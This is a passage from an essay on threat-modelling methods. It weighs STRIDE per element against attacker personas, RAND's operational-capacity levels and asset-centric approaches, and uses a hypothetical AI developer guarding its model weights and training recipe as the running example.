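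After the weights arrive, the inference process keeps them in memory, and an attacker who can read that memory doesn't need to break into the store. The information disclosure prompt for the inference process covers this threat, and the elevation of privilege prompt covers one way an attacker might gain that access.

Abi-Antoun and colleagues built a tool that warns whenever data flows from a more trusted element to a less trusted one. The suggested remedy is to make sure no sensitive information leaks through the flow. That's good advice for most software but impossible to follow here, because the flow contains only the weights. The company has to protect the inference machines about as carefully as the store, or accept that the weights are only as safe as those machines.

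### Choosing mitigations and checking the work

Shostack lists four ways to deal with a threat, in order of preference: redesign the system, use a standard mitigation, invent a new one (with caution), or accept the risk in line with company policy. For the weights, a redesign might move the inference machines into the same protected zone as the store, so that only customers' requests and the model's answers cross the boundary. Encryption and access controls are standard mitigations. A home-made scheme for scrambling the weights would be an invention, and engineers who invent their own security measures often get them wrong.

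To check the work, the team verifies that the diagram matches the finished code, that it has considered every applicable threat, and that each threat has a mitigation. In slides for a conference talk, Shostack (2008) sets a lower minimum of applying STRIDE to each element that touches a trust boundary. At the AI developer, that would mean covering the three flows that cross a boundary and the five elements at their ends, which account for 28 of the 61 prompts.

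This shortcut saves more than half the work, but it skips training and evaluation. Osterman would accept that in most cases, because the first rule in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, Threat Modeling Rules of Thumb* is that you don't really care about data that hasn't crossed a trust boundary. Microsoft's 2006 article recommends spending less effort on flows inside a boundary, but not ignoring them, because the person who drew the diagram may have been wrong about which machine something runs on. This more cautious approach seems right for this company, because the people best placed to falsify a safety evaluation are employees, and the diagram has no boundary between them and the evaluation process.

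### How Microsoft came to this method

STRIDE is older than the rest of the method. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) introduced its six categories and recommended that every Microsoft product team use them during design. The paper appeared in an internal company journal and, according to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, didn't become public for more than a decade.

Kohnfelder and Garg had already sorted threats by the type of product they apply to. Server software was subject to elevation of privilege, for example, while desktop applications mostly weren't, because they relied on the operating system to separate privileged and ordinary users. Sorting threats this way helped a team decide which categories of threat to worry about, but not where in the product to look for them.

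Over the next few years Microsoft produced more than one new process a year. Its engineers were using data-flow diagrams by about 2001, though not always as the starting point. The company's 2003 guide began with assets. *Threat Modeling*, a 2004 book by Frank Swiderski and Window Snyder of Microsoft, combined data flows with the attacker's perspective. Its chapter on how an adversary sees an application comes before the one on modelling the application, according to the table of contents reproduced by the bookseller Powell's.

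The processes also kept getting longer. The version in Microsoft's 2006 book on secure development had nine steps, and others had as many as eleven. Shostack, in *Twenty Years of Scaling Threat Modeling* (2026), remembers roughly 17 steps, depending on the version. The first step was to list all your assumptions, which he calls impossible. On his first day at Microsoft, in June 2006, his manager told him something like "This threat modeling thing isn't working. Fix it."

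The old processes worked well when an expert was in the room, but engineers got stuck without one. In a 2007 blog post, Shostack gives the example of a team that works on GDI, a Windows graphics library, and has to list the assets GDI owns. A security expert might manage it, but anyone else would stop, not knowing whether they could skip the step. One complaint on his slides reads "We're a component, we don't have assets". The advice to think like an attacker didn't help either, because it meant nothing to many engineers, who were reluctant to admit this. To illustrate the problem, Shostack liked to ask security experts to try thinking like a professional chef.

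Teams also had trouble with STRIDE. They would go through the diagram asking what the spoofing threat was against one component or another, and Osterman recalls that the results were haphazard. Two of his colleagues, Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard, solved this with an unpublished analysis of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and cases that Microsoft's security response team had handled. They found that the threats clustered by type of element, and the ticks in the chart are based on those clusters. Microsoft called the new method STRIDE per element.

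So the chart summarises what had gone wrong in Microsoft's products by the mid-2000s. Shostack says it focuses on the kinds of problems for which Microsoft issues updates, and that other organisations might extend or replace it.

Microsoft has since moved partly back toward starting from assets. It now asks teams to write down use cases and assets, including "machine learning models and training data", before they draw the diagram. STRIDE comes third, and Microsoft warns that it is no substitute for thinking like an attacker. Microsoft still tells trainees in *Threat Modeling Focused Approaches* that its engineers focus on protecting the system.

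### Why engineers can use it

The method relies on Shostack's point that the people who build software know it best. Microsoft had every member of a development team take part for that reason. The chart also makes it easy to divide the work. For instance, networking specialists can take the prompts about flows without needing to understand how training works.

Starting from the system doesn't take much training. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, Osterman says that people can produce competent threat models with relatively little. People at Microsoft had to, because few had much training: Shostack assumed in 2008 that most of those doing the work there had received at most two hours in the previous few years. Universities can also teach the method, and the University of Wisconsin's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025) is a recent course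 text on it.

The time required varies widely. Shostack expects a team with an experienced person helping to diagram a single component and find threats against it in about an hour. A small start-up's whole system might take a few hours to a week. Four people spent several months just diagramming the data flows of a large online service.

The 61 prompts also give the team a clear stopping point, whereas brainstorming ends when the team runs out of ideas or time. But finishing the prompts doesn't prove the system is secure. Microsoft's 2006 article acknowledges that two components that each resist spoofing on their own may still be vulnerable once connected, often because one was designed on assumptions that no longer hold.

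Most of the evidence that the method works comes from the people who designed it. The same article reports that in nearly every case, teams at Microsoft found a design problem that might otherwise have gone unnoticed until much later. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many problems they missed or whether another method would have found more. Answering those questions would take studies that compare methods directly. When a reviewer of Shostack's 2008 paper asked for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones, he replied, "I make no such claim." He claimed only that they were useful for the problems Microsoft had identified.

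### Too many threats of unequal weight

The chart marks every threat with the same tick, however serious it is. At the AI developer, theft of the weights is one of 61 prompts, and so is an interruption to the supplier's data feed, which might delay the company's work by an afternoon.

By Osterman's count, even a component with a tiny diagram has at least 18 threats, many or most of which aren't meaningful. If the component is a service that any program may use, for example, it hardly matters whether one program impersonates another. Shostack defends going through such cases, arguing that a team has to examine a possibility to know that it is uninteresting, though he would like each one to take less time.

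That's reasonable for 18 threats, but large systems have far more. The AI developer's diagram averages about 3.6 prompts per element, and at that rate a diagram with 150 elements would have about 540. Abi-Antoun and colleagues mention a Microsoft project with more than 1,400 completed diagrams. Even with ten elements each, those diagrams would produce around 50,000 prompts.

A team needs a way to rank a list like that. Microsoft tried DREAD, a scheme for scoring risks, but Shostack found that it added numbers without defining their scales, which made guesses look like calculations. Trust boundaries help by showing which elements are most exposed, but they don't show what the company would lose, so the team still has to discuss assets.

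### When the diagram is wrong

Osterman points out that the list of threats stays the same only as long as the diagram is accurate and the design doesn't change. Developers draw the system as they believe it works, and they can be mistaken.

Abi-Antoun and colleagues tested this by recovering diagrams from compiled programs. Their tool checks which functions a program calls. If the program calls the Windows functions for reading the Registry, a database of settings, the Registry should be on the diagram. The tool then compares the recovered diagram with the developers' diagram and marks the differences.

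Even the diagram of Minesweeper, a simple game that came with Windows, was missing two entry points: the Registry and Game Explorer, the part of Windows that enforced parental controls on games. The threat model for a program that handles internet domain names referred to program files that no longer existed. The recovered diagram of that program led the researchers to a call to a function that the documentation discouraged because of its security loopholes.

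These are only a few programs, and the tool also made many mistakes. For part of a large operating system, its early attempts produced 74 disagreements with the developers' diagram. It took an hour's meeting and some emails to account for them, and none was a security flaw. Still, developers left two entry points off a diagram of Minesweeper, so they could easily leave one off a diagram of an AI company. Suppose an engineer copies the weights to a spare machine for a week of testing. The diagram still shows two flows out of the weights store when there are now three, and the team can complete all 61 prompts without considering the unprotected copy.

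### What has no box

Even an accurate data-flow diagram leaves out some threats. Kohnfelder and Garg listed several that software alone couldn't deal with. They wrote that there is very little Microsoft can do to protect a system from an administrator who turns against it, and that most software simply assumes the building is secure. Data-flow diagrams have no symbol for physical entrances such as doors, so they wouldn't show a thief stealing the weights by carrying the disks out of the AI developer's data centre.

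The training recipe is a harder case, because forty researchers carry it in their heads. Putting the researchers on the diagram wouldn't prompt the team to ask whether one of them might tell a rival the recipe. The method treats people as outside parties, and for outside parties the chart has ticks only for spoofing and repudiation. It would prompt the team to ask only whether someone could impersonate a researcher and whether a researcher could deny having done something.

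Shostack says another organisation might add "information disclosure by external entity" to the chart, though he had privacy in mind. The AI developer could add that tick, which would bring its total to 63 with the two existing outside parties, or 66 with the researchers as a third. But it would probably do so only if someone had already realised that the recipe was worth stealing.

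## Starting from attackers

A team might start from attackers because a weakness matters only if somebody wants to exploit it and can. None of the 61 STRIDE prompts for the AI developer includes a motive, so a team could go through them all without learning which threats anyone would carry out. Describing attackers also covers things a diagram can't show, such as an attacker's grudge.

### Persona non Grata

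Product designers often write personas, which are detailed descriptions of imaginary users that draw on data about real ones. A persona might be a retired accountant of 76 who enjoys technology as long as it stays out of his way. Researchers at DePaul University adapted the idea to people the designers don't want as users, and called the method Persona non Grata. Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, a set of slides from the Software Engineering Institute, describes four steps and gives the example of a contractor called Mike:

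1. **Motivations.** The team decides why this person would attack, perhaps for money, revenge, recognition or fun. Mike used to install radio-controlled sewage equipment for a local authority. After leaving the contractor he applied for a job with the authority, which turned him down, and he wants to get even with both of them.
2. **Goals.** The team states what the attacker wants to happen and how they hope to get away with it. Mike wants raw sewage to leak into parks and rivers. He also wants the leaks to look like malfunctions, so that the public blames the authority and his old employer.
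3. **Skills.** These include equipment, access and useful acquaintances. Mike knows the control computers, their programs and the radio system, and can get hold of specialised equipment.
4. **Misuse cases.** The team works out how the attacker could reach those goals. Mike steals a control computer and a radio from his old employer, sets up a fake pumping station, disables the alarms at the real ones and orders them to release sewage.

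The early steps help predict the later ones. Mike disables the alarms because he wants the leaks to look like accidents, whereas an activist who wanted publicity might leave them on. His history also suggests defences that have little to do with software, such as checking that departing contractors return their equipment. A team using STRIDE would probably also consider a fake pumping station, as a form of spoofing, but might not think about who had the equipment to build one.

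Mead modelled Mike on Vitek Boden, whom an Australian court convicted of causing sewage releases in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, in 2000. The example therefore shows what a good persona looks like, but not that the authority's engineers would have thought of Mike before the attack. When 108 students applied the method to a system of drones, the attackers they imagined included an angry engineer, a bored and greedy pilot, an activist and a world-famous hacker who wanted recognition. These are plausible, but they are also the ones most people would think of first.

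Mead's institute later built the personas into a longer method with two checks. The team drops any persona who is unlikely or has no realistic way to attack. It also checks whether any persona could use each attack vector, and adds a new one if none could. At the AI developer, the second check could reveal that nobody had considered a dishonest data supplier.

Suppose the AI developer's team writes a persona named Ruth, one of the forty researchers who know the training recipe. The company has passed her over for promotion, and she wants a senior job at a rival without getting sued. She could describe the recipe in an interview, take her notes home, or persuade two colleagues to leave with her. None of this requires hacking. But Ruth has little reason to steal the weights, since the rival trains its own models and a copy would be strong evidence against her. The team would need a different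 persona for that threat.

### PASTA and ATT&CK

Teams using other methods consider attackers later. People often call PASTA (Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis) attacker-centric, but a team using it first sets out the business's objectives and describes the system. The team turns to likely attackers and their methods in the fourth of seven stages, and models the attacks in the sixth.

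ATT&CK catalogues techniques that real attackers have used, which can keep a persona from becoming pure fiction. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense recommends asking whether each threat could happen to this system and whether it has happened to anyone. A threat gets high priority if both answers are yes, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. Mike's attack would have been medium priority in 1999 and high priority after Boden's conviction.

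Relying on recorded attacks favours those that somebody has noticed. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report on how attackers might steal AI models, draws on interviews with 32 experts. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that relies on public records will therefore learn more about criminals who get caught than about undetected spies.

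### Shostack's objections

Shostack accepts that some people are good at thinking like an attacker and that this helps them analyse designs, but he doubts that it works as a general method.

Shostack's first objection is that when many different people use a program, its maker will find it hard to estimate attackers' resources, abilities and motives. The same spreadsheet program may run in a hospital, a defence ministry and a family home, each with its own enemies. Mike is a useful persona partly because a single authority ran the sewage system and could have listed its former contractors.

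He had also seen the advice to think like an attacker fail at Microsoft. In Shostack + Friends' *Think Like An Attacker* (2008), he explains that most people don't know what matters to attackers, how attackers spend their days or how they approach a problem. He compares giving the advice without teaching these things to telling someone to "just ride the bike!", and says the teaching takes a university term or more.

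John Kelsey, a former security consultant, replied in the comments that clever designers tend to like their systems, and so spend their time thinking of reasons why an attack is impossible. He often found major problems by sitting down with a designer and asking why he couldn't do one thing or another. The designer usually had all the information needed to find the attack but hadn't been looking for it. If that is typical, engineers may be able to find attacks without knowing how attackers spend their days, as long as somebody makes them look.

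In Kelsey's examples, though, that person was Kelsey himself. He suspected, though he admitted he had no data, that the attacker's mindset is a talent people can develop but probably can't create. If so, a company can't expect it of every engineer, which is close to Shostack's own view. STRIDE may be a partial substitute, because it makes engineers consider tampering even if they don't believe it is possible. Shostack later recommended on Shostack + Friends (2016) that, instead of trying to think like an attacker or following a checklist, people use a structured approach or consider how each known threat might apply to their own system.

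Shostack's last objection is that the process may not be reproducible. Two teams that imagine different attackers will find different threats, and it isn't clear how to train them to agree. Persona non Grata gives teams fixed steps, and Mead reports that it produced more consistent results than two other methods, though over a narrower range of threats. For anyone who starts from attackers, Shostack recommends a small standard set of written "anti-personas".

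### The foreign army

Shostack makes an exception for a foreign army with a known doctrine, physical limits and weapons that take a long time to develop. He writes that starting from attackers works very well against such an army, but less well against a loose group of anonymous hackers. An army's doctrine indicates what it will probably try, and its physical limits rule some things out. Because new weapons take years to develop, a description of the army also stays accurate for a while, so a country whose neighbour has no landing craft doesn't need to plan for that neighbour to land on its beaches this year.

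Frontier AI developers look like candidates for this exception. They mostly defend their own offices and data centres, not millions of customers' computers, so they can study their own enemies, some of which are states. But the developers only partly fit Shostack's description.

An AI developer may be sure that a foreign intelligence service wants its model weights without knowing how the service would try to get them. RAND expects capable attackers to have methods that defenders haven't discovered and gives examples of states that used new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else.

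Physical limits help protect some assets. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which makes it easier to notice someone copying them, but someone could explain the training recipe in a conversation. Money limits attackers less than it seems, because a state that has already built its hacking tools can reuse them for much less than they cost to develop.

States spend years building up the means to attack, but they do it out of sight, so their preparation doesn't give much warning either. Satellites can photograph a shipyard, but nothing comparable reveals a team of hackers in an office block. The developer can therefore name its most serious attackers but can't predict their methods very well, so it makes sense to describe these attackers by their strength.

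### Five levels of ability

RAND starts from attackers, using five operational capacities. Its 2024 definitions of these capacities compare an attack to the work of a team of a given size. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reprints them.

| Level | Comparable team | Time | Budget, up to | What the team starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
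| OC1: amateur attempts | one person with limited professional expertise | several days | $1,000 | no infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | one broadly capable professional | several weeks | $10,000 | personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | ten experienced professionals, or one insider with far fewer resources | several months | $1 million | major infrastructure but no access; the insider has significant access |
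| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, spying and physical operations | a year | $10 million | vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | years | $1 billion | infrastructure and access built up over decades |

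With this scale, a company can ask whether it would withstand 100 experienced people spending a year and $10 million trying to steal its weights, without having to decide which country wants them or how that country's spies usually work. Each level includes the abilities of the ones below it, so defences against that level, OC4, should also stop the lower ones.

Each level describes an operation rather than the organisation behind it. A capable group of hackers counts as OC2 when it attacks strangers at random, but can reach OC3 when it spends months on a chosen target. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that matter most to them. A developer therefore has to judge how much a state wants the developer's weights as well as how capable the state is, even though motive is no longer listed separately.

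RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies a lot. OC3 groups disgruntled employees with criminal syndicates because defending against either requires a similar investment, even though the measures differ. Mike doesn't fit the scale well either. He is one person without much money, which suggests OC1 or OC2, but he is dangerous because he knows the equipment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues account for people like him by including former employees in their list of attack vectors. Their experts considered that vector feasible even for OC1, mainly because it depends on the defender's mistakes.

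In the 2024 report, experts also scored how likely each level was to succeed with each of 38 attack vectors. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points. The scores are for one operation against an average technology company with basic security. If one attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). So a company should consider how many amateurs there are before dismissing them because each is likely to fail.

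### How attacker profiles age

The experts scored what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND (2024) warned that some of the scores might change substantially. Finding and exploiting a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about scored 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, from OC1 to OC5, so amateurs had little chance and states were very likely to succeed. RAND marked seven attack vectors whose nature could change very rapidly, including social engineering but not the exploitation of unknown flaws.

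On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with unusually strong hacking abilities. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the AI policy institute IAPS, Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 major organisations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending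 on the search. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, disagrees that there was a jump. Meserole, who runs an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, told Congress that the new abilities continued a trend that had been visible for years. The disagreement matters less for maintaining an attacker profile than it might seem, because the trend itself is fast. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and shortened that to 4.7 months in February 2026. The newest models then did better than the shorter estimate predicted, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Even at the estimated rates, a company that updates its profiles once a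 year would miss about one and a half to two and a half doublings between updates.

Reports differ on how much this helps weak attackers. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users found skilled people still had to direct the models and check their work. But Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of doubtful skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two older models. He gave vague instructions, and the AI did much of the technical work. He revealed his name by editing his CV on a machine he was using for the attacks. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with a free model on his own computer.

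That case fits the 2024 scores better than it first appears, because RAND's experts had already given amateurs a 40 to 60 percent chance of getting in through flaws a company had failed to patch. The number of companies that one weak attacker could breach this way seems to be new.

Anthropic's restriction mainly delayed stronger attackers. Rosen and Covino estimate in *After Mythos* that China's AI ecosystem is seven or eight months behind America's. If that lag is counted from April, China would have a comparable model around the end of 2026.

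A company that still relies on the 2024 scores could update them in two ways. One is to leave each attacker at the same level and raise the scores. RAND pairs each operational capacity with a security level, and a defence is first required at the lowest level where attackers score above 1. Raising OC2's score for unreported flaws from 2 to 4 wouldn't change where any defence is first required, because the score was already above 1. Raising OC1's score from 1 to 2 would require even the most basic security level to include defences against unreported flaws.

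The other way is to keep the scores the same and move attackers to a higher level if AI makes them capable enough. RAND defines each level by comparison with a human team, so one person whose AI does the work of ten experienced professionals could count as OC3. Either approach is reasonable, but a company that used both would count the AI's help twice.

Personas need the same kind of revision. A new AI model doesn't change Ruth's resentment or her hopes of a better job, but it could help her hack, which the team assumed she couldn't do. Because of that assumption, the team may have left out a misuse case in which she breaks into a colleague's files to get the part of the recipe she doesn't know. The team should date its description of her skills and reread it whenever a much more capable model comes out.

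## The objection that asset lists turn into inventories, and the replies

Shostack objects to starting from assets as well as from attackers. He grants that a focus on assets looks like common sense. His complaint is that a team which tries it often ends up with an inventory, a long list of things the organisation has, and is no closer to finding a flaw. His argument, which he has spread over a textbook and several blog posts, has five premises:

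1. "Asset" has several meanings, so people list different things.
2. Nothing tells a team which items belong on the list or when it is complete.
3. No direct line runs from an asset to a threat.
4. A team that traces an asset to every place where someone could reach it ends up with a model of the system, and pays more for it than if it had drawn the system first.
5. Assets help a team rank threats, but the ranking can wait until it has found them.

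A good reply to one premise can leave the others unanswered. The fullest version of the argument, in Shostack's 2014 textbook, may change soon. He has announced a second edition for 2 February 2027, with roughly half of it new or substantially rewritten.

### People mean different things by the word

Some people call every element of a diagram an asset, in addition to the things defenders value, the things attackers want and the stepping stones to either. "That way lies madness", Shostack wrote in 2008. Shostack (2014) gives a more practical reason to avoid this in *Architecting for Success*, a later chapter of the textbook: engineers have to keep translating "asset" back into the word they would naturally use, such as "computer".

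Loose definitions of "asset" are still in use. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), which the web's main standards body wrote for people who develop and implement its specifications, describes an asset as something valuable, "such as the elements inside a Threat Model". One reader could take that to mean a user's password, and another the server that checks it.

The obvious reply is to define "asset" and separate its senses. The documentation for threatware, a threat-modelling tool, does this with two tables, one for functional assets, which are the attacker's end goals, and one for technical assets, which an attacker would compromise to reach those goals. At the example AI developer, the weights would go in the first table and an administrator's password in the second. *ATLAS* (2026), a chip-security paper unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name, similarly counts anything that protects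 a primary asset as a secondary asset.

This mostly solves the problem within a single team, but it doesn't make people agree about value. *The analysis approach of ThreatGet* (2021), which describes a tool that lets users mark assets on a diagram, warns that identifying and valuing assets depends largely on the stakeholders involved. A finance director and an engineer could both accept threatware's definitions and still disagree about whether the company's reputation belongs in the first table. That disagreement may be worth having, but it takes time the team meant to spend looking for threats.

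### The wheelbarrow

The Shostack + Friends Blog post *Threat modeling the Dread Pirate Roberts way* illustrates the trouble with completeness with a scene from *The Princess Bride*. Westley, Inigo and Fezzik are planning to attack a castle and rescue Buttercup. Westley says a wheelbarrow would be a great help, and the other two recall that they left one on top of an albino. Westley asks why they didn't list it among their assets.

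Shostack defends Inigo and Fezzik, who leave a wheelbarrow off their list of assets in *The Princess Bride*. Anyone who builds a model has to leave out details that seem irrelevant, and a ten-dollar wheelbarrow usually is. He writes that security experts love to complain about omissions, but a fair complaint requires a definition of an asset, a threshold of importance and some idea of what a good list looks like. He thinks these are easier to provide for the technology than for assets.

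The scene also supports him because the wheelbarrow becomes important only when Westley has a plan that needs one. Few US agencies would have listed their email-signing keys as valuable before someone thought of forging an official's email. If people recognise some assets only after imagining an attack, a list they write beforehand will have gaps, however careful they are.

A team can respond by listing everything. The textbook's appendix shows how broad such a list can become, with examples of computers ranging from database servers to Kindles and examples of people that include "any employee" and "citizens". Shostack asks readers to consider the risks and difficulties of asset-centric modelling before they use the lists.

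In *Assets, Again*, Shostack describes a real case in which someone responsible for application security asked for his opinion of a process. It required teams to describe their assets thoroughly, including infrastructure, software, protocols and data storage, and to identify and classify the whole organisation's network devices, servers, endpoints and applications. Shostack asks why a protocol is an asset, what the classification is for, and why the list couldn't just be "computers and applications". He also asks why a team concerned with business processes should cover the infrastructure, which the operations staff could model separately. His remedy is to begin with "What are we working on?" and leave out whatever the answer excludes.

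That case is partly about scope, since a team told to diagram the whole organisation thoroughly would also have got stuck. But the word "asset" made things worse. Every server and protocol is valuable to somebody, so the definition gave the team no reason to leave anything out.

The best reply is to use a closed list of asset types. A team that uses the eight types from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues only has to check which of them its system contains, and doesn't have to decide whether something like staff morale counts as an asset. However, they say that the components of each type depend on what the system does and how its developers built it. Even "inputs" covers several different things, and the team still has to decide which of them to examine. In OCTAVE, the team instead agrees on a measure of harm first and then keeps only the critical assets. That provides a threshold, but the team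 can still miss an asset that it doesn't recognise as valuable.

Diagrams have a similar weakness. Shostack himself complains that many methods require a diagram without saying how much diagramming is enough. But a team can compare a diagram with the finished program, which is how researchers found the entry points missing from the Minesweeper diagram. A team has nothing comparable to check an asset list against.

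### From an asset to a threat

Suppose a team writes "customers' credit cards" on a whiteboard. The team now knows what to look for, but it needs another method to work out where in the software to look and how someone might get at the cards. Shostack therefore asks why the team doesn't start by making the model it will have to search anyway. With a diagram, the team can immediately check each data flow for three of the STRIDE threats.

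Several methods do connect assets to threats. tmart234, in *PASTA, Attack Trees, Did We Do a Good Job*, sets out the chain that PASTA uses. It goes from an asset through a use case, a threat, an abuse case, a vulnerability and an attack pattern to an impact. For the credit cards, it might go like this:

- **Asset:** the customers' saved card details.
- **Use case:** a customer looks up a saved card.
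- **Threat:** someone reads another customer's card details.
- **Abuse case:** a logged-in customer changes the account number in the request.
- **Vulnerability:** the server doesn't check who owns the account.
- **Attack pattern:** a catalogue entry describes this way of getting at other people's records.
- **Impact:** the thief makes fraudulent purchases.

tmart234, who writes about medical-device security, admires the chain but thinks most teams stall around the move from threats to vulnerabilities, because they lack the libraries that would take them further. The example also shows how little of the chain comes from the asset. Nobody could get from "card details" to the unchecked account number without knowing how the software handles a request. The chip-security template in *ATLAS* has a similar dependence, since it requires attack surfaces as well as assets. Someone with ordinary software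 access might use the command prompt, while someone with the hardware might prefer the debugging interface.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' method is the most serious challenge to Shostack on this point, because a program can trace the connection from assets to threats. The method matches what attackers could do to each asset with what each attack in a catalogue requires. If the asset list includes "weights", the catalogue leads directly to model theft. Taken literally, Shostack's claim that no direct line runs from assets to threats is false for a team that has such a catalogue.

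But the program has to compare the catalogue with *F*, the capabilities that attackers could gain over the assets. Suppose a team has the catalogue and a list of assets but has never examined its system. If the team assumes that attackers can do nothing, *F* is empty and the program rules out every attack. If it assumes that they can do anything, *F* contains all 72 combinations of eight asset types and nine capabilities, and the program reports every attack in the catalogue. Either way, a careless company and a well-defended one with the same assets would get the same answer. Telling them apart requires an accurate *F*, which the team can get only by studying the system.

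Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept this, since their procedure relies on the team's existing security analysis. They give the example of a dataset that a company collects with a camera. An attacker could alter the scene in front of the lens, disable the sensor, exploit a flaw in its driver, change the images in local storage, or intercept them on the way to a central server. The researchers find these possibilities by following the data from the outside world to where the company stores it, as a team drawing a data-flow diagram would.

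A design decision can change the threats to a system without changing its assets. Suppose a deployed AI system saves some of its traffic for later training. If the answers to users pass through the software that saves the data, an attacker who controls that software can alter or block them. If the developers move the software off that path to make the system faster, the asset list stays the same, but the attacker can no longer alter or block answers and can only read what the software collects.

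So the method does connect assets to threats, but it does so through a model of the system. How much that matters depends on whether the team already has threat models. A large manufacturer that has them for its products can use the method to learn how a known hardware flaw could affect the AI. A start-up with no such analysis would have to do one first, and would then be starting from the system, as Shostack recommends.

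### Following the money in a bank

Shostack's best example is a retail bank. He has worked on threat models for financial institutions, and he chose a bank because money is both what it wants to protect and what attackers want, which avoids the arguments about definitions. The asset list has one item, so there is no dispute about whether it is complete either.

A bank keeps its accounts in a general ledger, often on a mainframe. According to Shostack, the ledger is the only place where money really moves between accounts, so it seems the natural place to start. The team then has to ask what else can reach it. Shostack simplifies the rest of the bank into the desktops and laptops that employees use for daily work and the systems that routinely touch the ledger. The latter include the website that shows customers their balances, the systems for credit cards and transfers between banks, and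 the software that calculates taxes.

Many of these systems can reach the ledger, though through several layers of controls and translation. Even the tax software, which ideally could only read the accounts, can often move money because it manages deductions and enforces withholding. Naming money as the asset therefore barely narrows the set of systems to consider. A team that lists every system with access to the ledger will essentially have modeled the bank's software. It will also have done more work than a team that drew the software directly, because it needs people who can explain the business processes and an extra layer showing how the money moves.

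The example is convincing for a bank, but some assets are connected to much less of the system. If 190 of a bank's 200 systems can reach the ledger, naming money as the asset lets the team set aside only the other 10, or 5 percent. Naming the salary spreadsheet let the team set aside about 95 percent of the programs on the manager's laptop. Shostack's premise holds only for assets that most of the system has to use. Whether an AI developer's weights are more like the ledger or the spreadsheet has to be worked out separately.

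Tracing the money may also justify some of the extra work. A team that records what each system can do to the ledger, not just whether it has access, will notice that the tax software can move money and can then ask whether it needs to. A diagram could show this too, but only if the person drawing it knows what the tax software can do as well as what it is for.

In a review of the textbook, Gunnar Peterson replied that starting from assets engages more of the organisation and ties threats to business harm. He accepted starting from the software at a software company, but thought it worked less well at a bank, in a supply chain or at a healthcare company. He also accepted that assets involve the extra work Shostack complains about, but considered it worthwhile because the additional people are the ones who know what a loss would do to the business.

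ISACA's *threat modeling revisited* describes a recent method similar in spirit to Peterson's. ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, wants executives and board members involved from the start so that they agree on what the enterprise is protecting and why. In its example, a financial institution decides to protect its online banking platforms and transaction data against ransomware and breaches. That is much narrower than "money", so it partly avoids the ledger problem. But the executives narrowed the list by deciding on scope, and they could have made the same decision about a diagram. ISACA next maps how the business operates and identifies business assets from that map, so here too a model comes before the detailed list, though it is a model of the business.

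Shostack says the usefulness of assets depends on who you are, by which he mainly means how close you are to the code. The closer you are, the less he thinks assets help. At a bank, analysts, architects and project managers translate the business's concerns, including its assets, into software requirements, so an engineer can start from the software without ignoring the money. This works only if the requirements convey those concerns well. An engineer told to "enforce tax withholding" may build exactly that without anyone mentioning that the program will be able to move customers' money.

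### Ranking before or after the search

Shostack doesn't think a team has to start with assets to use them for ranking. In his 2008 paper, he observed that asset-centric work often involves assessing or ranking risk. A team can do that after it has listed the threats, and then it only has to discuss the assets those threats affect.

tmart234 calls assets context rather than a starting point, and warns that teams who begin with them end up cataloguing value instead of finding flaws. In one example, two flaws both score 7.5 out of 10 on CVSS, a widely used severity scale, but one is in a surgical imaging system during an operation and the other is in an office dashboard. The hospital shouldn't treat them the same way. To see why, the team has to know what each system is for, but it could have found both flaws before considering that.

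The best reply is that a team may run out of time. The AI developer can work through its 61 STRIDE prompts and rank the results afterwards, but a team with several hundred prompts and time for only 200 has to skip the rest. If it hasn't discussed what matters most, it will probably skip whatever comes last. Shostack's advice to begin with flows that cross a trust boundary is itself a way of ranking before the search, though by exposure rather than by the size of the loss.

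Early ranking also has a drawback, because a team that looks only at what it values most may never consider the email-signing keys or the wheelbarrow. It is hard to settle by argument which effect is larger, but researchers have compared risk-first with risk-last analysis in an experiment.

### Who should take the objection seriously

Most of the argument holds for people who build software. They usually know the system better than the business, and they need some model of the system to find flaws. Shostack adds a psychological reason. He thinks people find threats best in a state of "flow", the absorbed concentration that comes with clear goals, quick feedback and a task of the right difficulty. Drawing a diagram gives engineers an early success at something familiar, whereas most developers never make lists of assets.

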